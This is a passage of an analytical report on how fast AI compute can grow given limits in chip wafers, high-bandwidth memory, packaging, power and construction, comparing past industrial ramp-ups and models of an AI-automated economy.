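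The rising-share calculation roughly estimates how long AI can keep taking wafers from other products. Suppose new AI compute grows 2.5x a year, and better chips account for 1.38x of that, the general trend that Pilz and colleagues cite. AI then needs 1.8 times as many wafers each year. If wafer supply grows 14% a year, AI's share rises from 12% to 100% in about 4.6 years, or around 2030. Supply growth of 25% a year would delay this by only about a year.

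The limit could arrive sooner, because some of the improvement in AI chips comes from putting more silicon into each one. AI companies also want the newest wafers most, and those are already scarce. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC was short of both 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer capacity. A month later, Wei said he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

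Analysts disagree about how strongly TSMC will respond. 张 cites forecasts for its 2027 capital spending of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, compared with an average of $75 billion across analysts. These forecasts imply growth of 1.2x to 1.45x. Because fabs take so long to build, the difference matters mainly for output after 2028.

### Memory

Memory makers can produce more high-bandwidth memory by converting production lines from the ordinary memory used in phones and computers. Each gigabyte gained this way means roughly three fewer gigabytes of ordinary memory for other buyers, because high-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte.

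The memory shortage is already raising costs for phone and computer buyers. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) cites a February forecast by the research firm Gartner that prices of memory and solid-state storage would rise 130% by the end of 2026. Gartner expected the increase to reduce PC shipments by 10.4% and smartphone shipments by 8.4% that year.

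Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls SK Hynix, said in early 2026 that the industry's wafer supply was more than 20% below demand. He said adding wafers takes at least four to five years. In October, SK Hynix said it expected the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

SK Hynix benefits if customers believe this forecast, because those who expect a long shortage will pay more and sign contracts sooner. Many evidently do believe it, since Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term agreements cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. These agreements are better evidence of a long shortage than the forecast is, but polysilicon buyers signed similar ones and tried to get out of them when prices fell.

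New memory plants will add little supply before 2028. SK Hynix is spending $13 billion on a plant in Cheongju, due at the end of 2027, but it will package and test high-bandwidth memory rather than produce more wafers. Samsung expects its next plant in Pyeongtaek to open by 2028, and Micron expects no output from its planned plant in Hiroshima before 2028. Until these plants open, most of the growth in supply has to come from converting existing lines and improving manufacturing.

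### Advanced packaging

Outside estimates differ widely on how fast TSMC will expand CoWoS, its main packaging technology for AI chips. Figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put capacity at 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and TSMC's target for 2027 at 227,000, which would be 2.1x growth in one year. 聯合新聞網's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營*, a Taiwanese news report, cites analysts who expect capacity to grow from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028, or 1.4x a year.

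Whether packaging will still be scarce in 2027 depends on which estimate is right. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication with its own analysts, expects TSMC's customers to need an average of 180,000 wafers a month that year, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. On the faster estimate, TSMC could have capacity to spare before the year ends. On the slower one, its capacity would average only about 160,000 wafers a month.

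Packaging is easier to expand than wafer or memory production. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, which is less than ASML's machines take. Packaging also costs less. In July, TSMC said that packaging, testing and mask-making together would receive only 10–20% of its 2026 capital spending (Statementdog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

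Because TSMC's packaging lines are full, AMD and Nvidia are sending some of their server processors to the packaging companies ASE and Amkor, which leaves more of TSMC's capacity for AI chips. DIGITIMES expects that in 2027 AMD and Nvidia will need 466,000 wafers' worth of packaging similar to TSMC's, 5.5 times as much as in 2026.

Testing capacity could be the next shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and that Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long. At those rates, a company needs several times as many testing machines to ship the same number of chips.

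### Transformers, electricians and grid approvals

Unlike a chip shortage, which limits AI compute everywhere, a shortage of grid connections limits it only in certain places. The Institute for Progress identified memory and packaging as near-term limits for all countries, and power as the main technological barrier in the United States. Companies that cannot get power in one region can build in another, though with some delay.

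In 2025, American buyers were typically waiting two to three years for a large transformer. Manufacturers are expanding, but AI companies have to compete with utilities, factories and solar farms for the output. AI's share of that output is probably small enough for the largest technology companies to outbid other buyers for several years, since a transformer is a tiny part of a data center's cost.

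The number of electricians is harder to increase, but electricians can easily move between projects. The United States had about 800,000 in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of around 9% over ten years. An apprenticeship usually takes four to five years. If data centers employed 5% of the country's electricians and doubled that number every year, they would need about 40% after three years. Long before then, wages would rise steeply and other construction would slow. Builders can reduce the need for electricians on site by assembling electrical equipment in factories.

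Grid approvals depend on regulators and grid operators, so companies cannot simply pay for more of them. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), compares projected electricity demand from data centers in 2030 with each region's generating capacity. Demand approaches half of capacity in Ireland but is below 10% in Texas, which the study describes as well placed to absorb new data centers. Yet Texas paused grid approvals for data centers in August 2026, so even a region with plenty of generating capacity may make new data centers wait for permission to connect.

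The pause will probably have little effect on data centers that open in the next year, because most of them should already have their approvals. If the pause lasts, developers will have to generate power on site or build elsewhere, and many of those who choose on-site power will join the queue for gas turbines.

Forecasts of electricity use also differ greatly. Chen and colleagues project that electricity use by six large technology companies will grow 13–17% a year to 2030, although AI's power needs have recently doubled every year. This is weak evidence that power supply will slow AI's growth to 13–17% a year, because the projection assumes how fast sites will expand and covers all of the companies' data centers, not only those used for AI.

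### One, three and six years ahead

Memory looks like the slowest input over the next year. Packaging is also scarce, but TSMC can expand it faster and share the work with other companies.

Memory is still the most likely limit three years ahead, in late 2029, but this is less certain. The plants due in 2028 should be producing by then, and memory makers are investing so heavily that ASML expects its equipment sales to them to rise about 75% in 2026. SK Hynix forecasts a shortage through 2030, which goes further than ASML's report that its largest customers expect demand to exceed supply through at least 2028. In the United States, grid connections may delay more sites than memory does, but owners can send the chips to sites with power.

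Six years ahead, in 2032, EUV machines and the fabs that use them look like the slowest inputs. By then AI will probably have taken most of the advanced wafers that other users are willing to give up, so its use of wafers could grow only slightly faster than the total supply. A new memory plant or power station ordered in 2026 could be running by 2032, but ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. This is the least certain of these judgments, because six years also gives ASML time to expand well beyond its current plans. It has not announced production targets for the years after 2028, although some customers already want to place orders for 2030.

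## Whether past rates cap AI compute growth

Forecasts based on suppliers' plans are too low when suppliers later do much more than they announced. Past ramp-ups are a useful check because they show what suppliers actually did. The table compares the main cases described so far with AI.

| What companies produced or added | Starting size | Best year | Sustained growth | Slowest input | How it ended |
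|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft, by airframe weight | 23 million pounds (1940) | 3.5x | 2.5x a year for 4 years | Machine tools, then metals and workers | The armed forces needed no more |
| US long-distance fiber routes | 50,000 km (1998) | 1.6x | 1.4x for 2 years | Fiber | Overbuilding, then almost no orders |
| US gas plants | 24 GW (2000) | 1.8x | 1.6x for 2 years | Turbines | Overbuilding |
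| Solar panels, worldwide | about 1 GW (2004) | 1.9x (since 2010) | 1.4x for 21 years | Polysilicon | Still growing, with idle factories |
| US tight oil | 0.8 million barrels a day (2010) | 1.9x | 1.5x for 4 years | Fracturing crews, then pipelines | The oil price collapsed |
| Electric-vehicle batteries | 165 GWh (2020) | 2.0x | 1.5x for 5 years | Lithium | Still growing, with idle factories |
| TSMC wafers | 12.4 million (2020) | 1.15x | 1.1x for 2 years | Fabs | Customers cut orders |
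| New AI compute | about 0.3 million H100-equivalents (2022, Nvidia only) | about 6x | 2.5x for almost 3 years | Memory | Still growing |

The fiber average includes routes that carriers had only planned for 2000. AI's starting size is the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Nvidia, and its best-year figure is the growth rate of quarterly additions in 2023.

Before AI, only aircraft output sustained growth of more than 2x a year. But in all five ramp-ups that ended, demand weakened before suppliers ran out of ways to expand, so these averages probably understate how fast the industries could have grown. Growth during shortages is better evidence, because suppliers could then sell all they made. Fiber production grew about 1.4x in 1999, and lithium production had been growing about 1.2x a year when its price rose tenfold. World chipmaking capacity grew less than 1.1x a year in 2021 and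 2022.

### The argument for a cap

Someone who thinks that past rates limit AI could argue as follows:

1. Large physical industries have rarely doubled their output every year for long.
2. AI compute depends on such industries, including chip fabs, memory plants and makers of electrical equipment.
3. Nothing about AI removes the limits on how fast those industries can grow.

If all three are true, AI compute cannot keep growing 2.5x a year for long.

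Advanced packaging is a partial exception to the first premise. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in early 2025 that packaging capacity had quadrupled in under two years, according to Tom's Hardware. Growth has since slowed. The research firm TrendForce projected that TSMC's capacity would rise from about 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 120,000–130,000 by the end of 2026, a 1.6x to 1.7x rise. TrendForce (2026) expects the packaging shortage, which began in 2023, to ease only slightly by 2027.

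The second premise is hard to dispute. Running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, according to Epoch AI, nearly as much as New York State uses at its peak. This is higher than the 20 GW given earlier because it includes a larger allowance for cooling, networking and other equipment. If power needs doubled every year, AI companies would need another 210 GW by the end of 2028, compared with the roughly 160 GW of gas plants that American developers added in the four years of their boom.

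However, the premises are about physical capacity, and AI compute also grows because chips improve. If better chips contribute 1.38x a year, the general trend cited earlier, compute can double every year while physical capacity grows only 1.45x. Solar, shale oil and vehicle batteries all grew at about that rate for at least four years. For compute to grow 2.5x a year, physical capacity must grow 1.8x a year, and only aircraft makers sustained a faster rate. The argument is therefore much stronger against 2.5x growth than against 2x.

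### How demand shocks changed growth

The third premise depends partly on how suppliers respond when demand jumps. Denain and Rivière collected six cases to estimate how fast robot production could grow. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the growth rates in those cases.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
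| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7 | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones, worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 | 16 months |

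Their range of 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable cases matches the middle four and excludes rubber and drones, whose starting counts make poor baselines. Both exclusions are reasonable, but so are several other ways of choosing the cases. The next table applies different choices to AI, assuming that new compute would otherwise grow 2.5x a year.

| Cases used | Acceleration | Implied growth in new AI compute |
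|---|---|---|
| Fiber in 1999 and chipmaking capacity in 2022 | 1.0–1.2 | 2.5x–3.0x |
| The two cases from the war in Ukraine | 1.2–1.7 | 3.0x–4.3x |
| Denain and Rivière's most comparable cases | 1.4–2.2 | 3.5x–5.5x |
| All six of their cases | 1.2–4.7 | 3.0x–11.6x |

If yearly additions grew 3.0x a year, they would be 27 times as large after three years. At 5.5x a year, they would be 166 times as large. The result therefore depends more on which historical cases are chosen than on the calculation. Fiber and chips are the only commercial cases in the table, and their sources of funding are the most similar to AI's. However, demand for ordinary chips rose much less in 2021 than demand for AI chips has since.

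Denain and Rivière also compared their historical range with what robot makers would have to build. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, past accelerations would imply production of 10 to 30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for factory construction and the supply of precision gears, they considered 5 to 10 million plausible and thought more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

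The same correction should be larger for AI. The gears are the scarcest robot part, but Denain and Rivière think gear makers could raise output 10 to 30 times in such a shock, partly because gears need less precision than chips and can be made without clean rooms. A robot factory in China can open within six to nine months, while a leading-edge fab takes four to five years.

### Whether AI has already had its demand shock

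An acceleration factor is useful only when applied to a growth rate from before the shock. If growth of 2.5x a year already reflects a shock, multiplying it by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 counts that shock twice.

The obvious shock was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia sold about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022 and 92,000 in the first quarter of 2023, a growth rate of about 1.4x a year. In the first quarter of 2024 it sold 571,000, 6.2 times as many as a year earlier. Additions across the industry have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

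Going from 1.4x to 2.5x is an acceleration of 1.8, in the middle of Denain and Rivière's range. The estimate is rough because Nvidia was switching chip generations in 2022 and growth may have been unusually slow. The total processing power of installed Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3x a year since 2019, and using that as the starting rate would reduce the acceleration to 1.1. But that average includes the boom years, so the true starting rate was probably lower. Today's growth therefore looks more like the rate after a shock than the rate before one.

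A second shock could still follow, and demand rose sharply in 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying customers faced usage limits and outages because the company was short of servers. Yet Epoch AI found no acceleration in new compute by October. Long lead times would produce such a delay, so it is too early to conclude that suppliers will not respond.

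### Longer lead times at larger scale

A September 2025 article in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, argued that AI companies' compute would grow more slowly as the companies got larger, even if they could raise the money. Posts in the newsletter give their authors' views, not necessarily Epoch AI's.

The argument is that investors expand compute in stages because the returns are uncertain, checking the results of each stage before paying for the next, and that each stage takes longer than the last because larger purchases require new construction.

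Lead times range from almost nothing for renting chips to four to five years for a new fab, growing by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI's estimate of two to three years for power plants may be optimistic. Large American plants have historically taken two to six years, but Epoch AI expected AI companies to overcome some of the usual delays.

A $300 billion investment would require new fabs because it might take tens or hundreds of millions of chips, and TSMC made only 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

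Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it about 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Longer lead times would postpone this to about 2035.

Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes slightly less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would delay the date by only about two years. The five-year delay depends on the assumption that delays accumulate because investors wait for results at every stage, and it would be shorter if investors committed earlier.

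Even on the delayed path, spending would have to grow about 1.5x a year to reach $1 trillion in 2035. If each dollar bought 1.4 times as much processing power as the year before, OpenAI's compute would still roughly double annually on average.

Epoch AI acknowledged several weaknesses in its argument. Better ways to predict the value of new models could let investors commit before they see revenue. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay to speed up construction. The article also says the added lead time might be four months per tenfold increase instead of eight, although its main estimate is about a year, so the central figure is unclear. The argument also concerns a company's total compute, so the largest training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if companies devoted more of their chips to them.

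Spending in 2026 has grown faster than the article assumed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's compute spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

This does not refute the argument, because much of the new compute was rented. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic got a very large data center without waiting for construction, but the world's total compute did not change.

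AI companies can keep increasing their compute faster than the world total only while others have a share to give up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

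They could then grow only about as fast as the whole industry. To sustain 4x growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. By 2030 it would be spending over $8 trillion, equal to nearly 8% of world output in 2026. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

### What high returns can change

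The best reason to doubt that past rates cap AI compute growth is that compute may be worth more to its buyers than warplanes or solar panels were. Those buyers may therefore pay whatever suppliers need to expand. High prices lead other buyers to give up their share of the supply and make it profitable to run factories around the clock.

High returns do much less to shorten construction than to increase the number of fabs being built. A chipmaker has to finish the clean room before it can install machines, and install the machines before engineers can start raising the yield. With enough money, chipmakers could start ten fabs at once instead of two, but each would still take about four years. High returns therefore affect how much capacity arrives around 2030 much more than how much arrives in 2028. High polysilicon prices had the same delayed effect.

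Some investors have committed money before seeing results. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $50 billion expansion in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion, much of it before revenue jumped in 2026. About $34.5 billion was for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Lenders provided another $15.2 billion for five data centers before construction began.

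This is good evidence against the assumption that investors always wait, though most of these lenders wanted protection. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, partly because the unguaranteed debt is also repaid last. The lenders are releasing the chip money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives.

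Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, the chips and data centers would cost about $900 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of the debt, it could be liable for more than $500 billion, so it may not be possible to extend such guarantees from one customer to the whole industry.

These loans also pay for chips and data centers, not for the fabs and memory plants with the longest lead times. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, but a memory plant it approved in late 2026 would produce little before 2030. The agreements therefore cover the years before the plant opens, and SK Hynix bears the risk of a later glut. GE Vernova has asked for minimum purchases in 2031–2035 to avoid this problem.

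AI companies have reasons not to sign such contracts. Axios points out that they often have to buy computing capacity before they know how much customers will want. Buying too much reduces profits. A commitment for 2031 is far riskier than one for 2027 because chips and AI models will have changed several times by 2031.

High prices have worked best at diverting supply from other buyers. The research firm Omdia found that chipmakers were increasingly prioritizing AI processors over those for computers and phones, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026). Computer and phone makers may face delays and higher prices, or have to stay with older manufacturing processes. But AI chips already use nearly all high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so advanced wafers are the only one of these inputs that AI chipmakers can still divert from other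 buyers in large amounts.

AI companies also lack a wartime government's powers. In 1942, the American government ordered car makers to stop making cars. AI companies can outbid phone makers for memory, but they cannot order them to stop making phones or decide whether a logic fab or a memory plant gets the next lithography machine.

This difference may be less important than it seems, because the wartime government's money probably mattered at least as much as its powers. To expand chip production in the same way, AI companies or governments would have to promise to pay for fabs and memory plants even if nobody wanted the chips. They would have to promise this four or five years before the plants could produce many chips.

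## Whether AI and robots could speed up the building

In every ramp-up described so far, people did the work and made the decisions. If AI could manage construction and direct robots to do the physical work, fabs and power plants might take much less time to build, and factories could run day and night without training new staff. No AI system can do this yet, but several researchers have estimated how fast industry would grow if one could.

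### From car plants to robot plants

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), starts his estimate of robot production from the wartime conversion of car plants. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each is 135 billion kilograms of machinery. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted plants produced half their old tonnage as robots, they would make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the plants could reach that rate in perhaps less than five years.

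He assumes that factories now make about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, so output would have to grow 10x every year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that this might be possible if a country believed robots would win it a war. He estimated that combat plane output grew tenfold in the first year or two of the wartime expansion and then roughly doubled each year. In official figures, American aircraft output by weight grew more slowly than 10x a year. It rose 12-fold over the two years from 1940 to 1942, and 3.5x in its best single year. At 3.5x a year, robot makers would need about nine years to reach a billion.

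Measuring by tonnage also makes robot production look easier than it is, because a robot has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. Todd acknowledges that a shortage of one part, such as a sensor, could limit production. Even if production reached the 5 to 10 million robots a year that Denain and Rivière considered plausible by the end of 2030, it would still need at least two more years of tenfold growth.

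Todd calculates that if car plants could not convert, reaching a billion would take 17 years with doubling every year. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in the past, but he does not derive this range.

### How quickly robots could double

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, uses two methods to estimate how long a fully automated industry would take to double its number of robots. It assumes the industry has today's machines and plentiful AI to control them.

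The first method compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers add about $1 of value a year for every $2 of physical capital they use, so they could replace that capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this time by a factor of two to four. They assume that running day and night would more than make up for the cost of labor, and estimate that replacement would take a year or less.

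The second method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But its makers would have to build new factories, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. These costs raise the estimate to one or two years. Cheaper AI management could lower it to about a year.

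Davidson and Hadshar trust the second method less, and their final estimate for the real world is more cautious, "on the order of a few years". One year is therefore the optimistic end of their range. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

Before robots take over the physical work, they expect AI to direct human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and receive constant advice. They multiply gains from better workers (2x), better-run firms (3x) and more manual workers (2x) to suggest roughly a tenfold increase in physical output. This calculation leaves out the limits of existing equipment. A fab that already runs more than 90% of the time cannot make ten times as many wafers just by giving its technicians better instructions.

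### The maximum growth rate of an automated economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, takes a more detailed approach in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The paper uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. For example, aluminum smelters buy electricity and ore, and aircraft makers buy aluminum. Companion tables record each industry's buildings and equipment. The latest detailed tables cover 2017.

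These tables make it possible to calculate how fast the economy could reproduce itself if robots did all the work and nobody consumed anything. Each good has three uses:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital needed for production

The calculation finds the largest growth rate, g, at which this balance holds for every good at once.

In a hypothetical economy with a single industry, each dollar of yearly output uses up 45 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacement equipment, leaving 50 cents for expansion. If a dollar of yearly output requires 90 cents of capital, the economy can grow at a rate of 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56 a year. If longer hours then get 1.4 times as much output from the same equipment, and it wears out no faster, each dollar of output needs only 64 cents of capital and 4 cents of replacement equipment. The growth rate rises to about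 0.80 a year.

The actual calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives almost the same two rates, 0.56 at current hours and 0.79 around the clock. The table adds one assumption at a time, with doubling times in brackets.

| Assumption added | Current hours | Around the clock, with normal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) |
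| More expensive mining and energy | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) |
| Construction delays | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) |

If machines never stopped, the rate in the second row would be 1.26. These rates compound continuously, so 0.56 means growth of 1.75x a year and 0.79 means 2.2x. A fully automated economy at current hours would therefore grow only about as fast as AI's suppliers must grow (1.8x a year) for compute to keep growing 2.5x a year.

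Its output would also shift toward machinery, which would rise from 1% of the total to 17%, and construction, which would rise from 5% to 20%. Robots and data centers together would make up only about 2% of output.

That small share depends on the cost of robots and computing. The calculation assumes a $30,000 robot body and one eight-chip server for every hundred or more workers. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in these costs would not slow growth much, but in the series' figures the doubling time at current hours rises from about 15 months to 25.

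The rate also depends on the energy source. If factories run around the clock, switching from fossil fuels to solar power with four-hour batteries would lower it from 0.79 to 0.45, and switching to nuclear power would lower it to 0.50. Four hours of storage would not run factories through the night, so the solar figure is optimistic.

Other changes would also speed up growth. Factories without people need no offices or payroll departments. When robot labor is cheap, older methods that used more workers and fewer machines become attractive again. With changes like these, the series' central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months, but this estimate rests on much less certain assumptions.

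### The first doubling

Today's economy cannot grow at these rates immediately because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. A simple model shows how long the change might take. A small automated sector reinvests everything it makes, while the rest of the economy stays the same size and invests a fixed share of its output in the automated sector. Total output has doubled when the two are equally large, which takes

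t = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × v / s)

Here t is the time in years, g is the automated sector's maximum growth rate, v is the capital needed per unit of yearly output, and s is the share of its output that the old economy invests. After t years, the automated sector's capital is (s/g) × (e^(gt) − 1) times the old economy's yearly output. Setting this equal to v times that output and solving for t gives the formula.

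If g is 0.56, v is 3 and s is 13%, roughly the share of American GDP that goes into buildings and equipment, then g × v / s is 12.9, the logarithm of 13.9 is 2.63, and t is 4.7 years. If investors contributed only 0.1% of output, doubling would take about 13 years. The time less than triples when investment falls by a factor of 130, because the automated sector soon funds most of its own growth.

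Binder also modeled the transition with 71 separate industries. In the model, a planner decides how much each industry invests, while people keep consuming what they consume today. Machinery and metals output doubles within months because both industries start small. Energy takes much longer because the economy already uses a lot of it and power plants are capital-intensive.

| Energy output compared with today | Years needed, current hours | Years needed, around the clock |
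|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4x | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8x | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These times assume that new plants work as soon as someone pays for them. With plausible construction delays and reinvestment rates, the first doubling takes about four to five years, even if work continues around the clock. For example, if the economy reinvests half its output and construction takes half a year, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. With 30% reinvested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

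Half a year is very fast. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The model also assumes capable robots from the first day and a planner who never invests in the wrong industry. The closest precedent for such a planner is the Controlled Materials Plan of 1943, but it allocated only three metals. But companies would probably have automated many factories before AI could do every job, which would shorten the transition.

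### The chip objection

Some readers of the series objected that cutting-edge chips would limit how fast everything else could grow. One argued that the chip industry is so complex, and its lead times so long, that higher spending might not expand it quickly, though this limit might not appear until after several doublings.

Binder answered that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that chipmakers could compensate for long lead times by starting more fabs. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a broader industry category in the tables could be hiding a bottleneck.

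That possibility is serious because the model treats advanced chips much like other electronics, and an industry-wide average hides their dependence on ASML. Starting enough fabs is also difficult because they take years to build. If chip demand doubled every year and a fab took four years to build, chipmakers would have to start 16 times as much capacity each year as they opened. If automation cut the construction time to one year, they would have to start only twice as much.

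Robots might shorten the time spent on construction and installing machines. They would help less with yield, because engineers often have to wait months to see from a finished wafer whether a change worked. AI could choose better experiments and run more of them at once, but it could not make each one much faster.

The objection also depends on how much computing each robot needs. At the model's central estimate, the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 could supply the computing for about 325 million workers. But that estimate is based on a comparison with the human brain, and its plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If each worker needed 100 times as much computing, the same chips would support only about 3 million workers, and the supply of advanced chips would probably limit the whole expansion.

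### Jobs that AI cannot do

The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, but that automating research alone might not. Much better AI scientists may therefore not be enough without capable robots.

Partial automation could also speed up the building less than expected. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost nearly all of their productivity growth up to 2023. But their model implies that the remaining weak links limit total output, because production needs every task.

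Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short, because workers from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. This works only if those workers have the right skills and live in the right places. A former driver in Ohio, for example, cannot quickly replace an equipment specialist at a fab in Taiwan.

### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

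Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures AI capabilities, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how soon AI could become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Self-sufficient AI systems would have enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a less than 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

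Lee expects repair to be a major obstacle. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out will not pay for itself, and robot hands are still much worse than human ones. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be so profitable. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

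Lee bases his view of robot adoption on machines that already work. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not common. He thinks it could take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots. Many jobs, including those at remote mines, would still need someone on site for the last 1% of the work.

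Lee's examples are good evidence that adoption takes longer than a successful demonstration suggests. They are weaker evidence about fabs, where automation could be far more profitable than it is in lunch delivery. Cotra's forecast depends on progress in both intelligence and robotics that nobody has yet seen. Lee and Cotra would both watch the quality of robot hands and how many humanoid robots factories make. Cotra would also track how many people the AI supply chain still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions.

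### What this means for AI compute by the early 2030s

Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But a delay of a few years could determine the result of a forecast of AI compute in 2032. Someone who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview about the model, commented that the analysis shows rapid growth is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

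If AI became able to do every job at the start of 2030, energy output would double around 2034, given plausible construction delays and savings. Even in the fastest case in the table, which has no construction delays, it would double only in mid-2032. AI compute could grow sooner by taking electricity from other users and getting new machinery early. But full automation in 2030 would come too late to add many fabs or power plants before the early 2030s, so any speedup before then would have to come from AI that still works alongside people.
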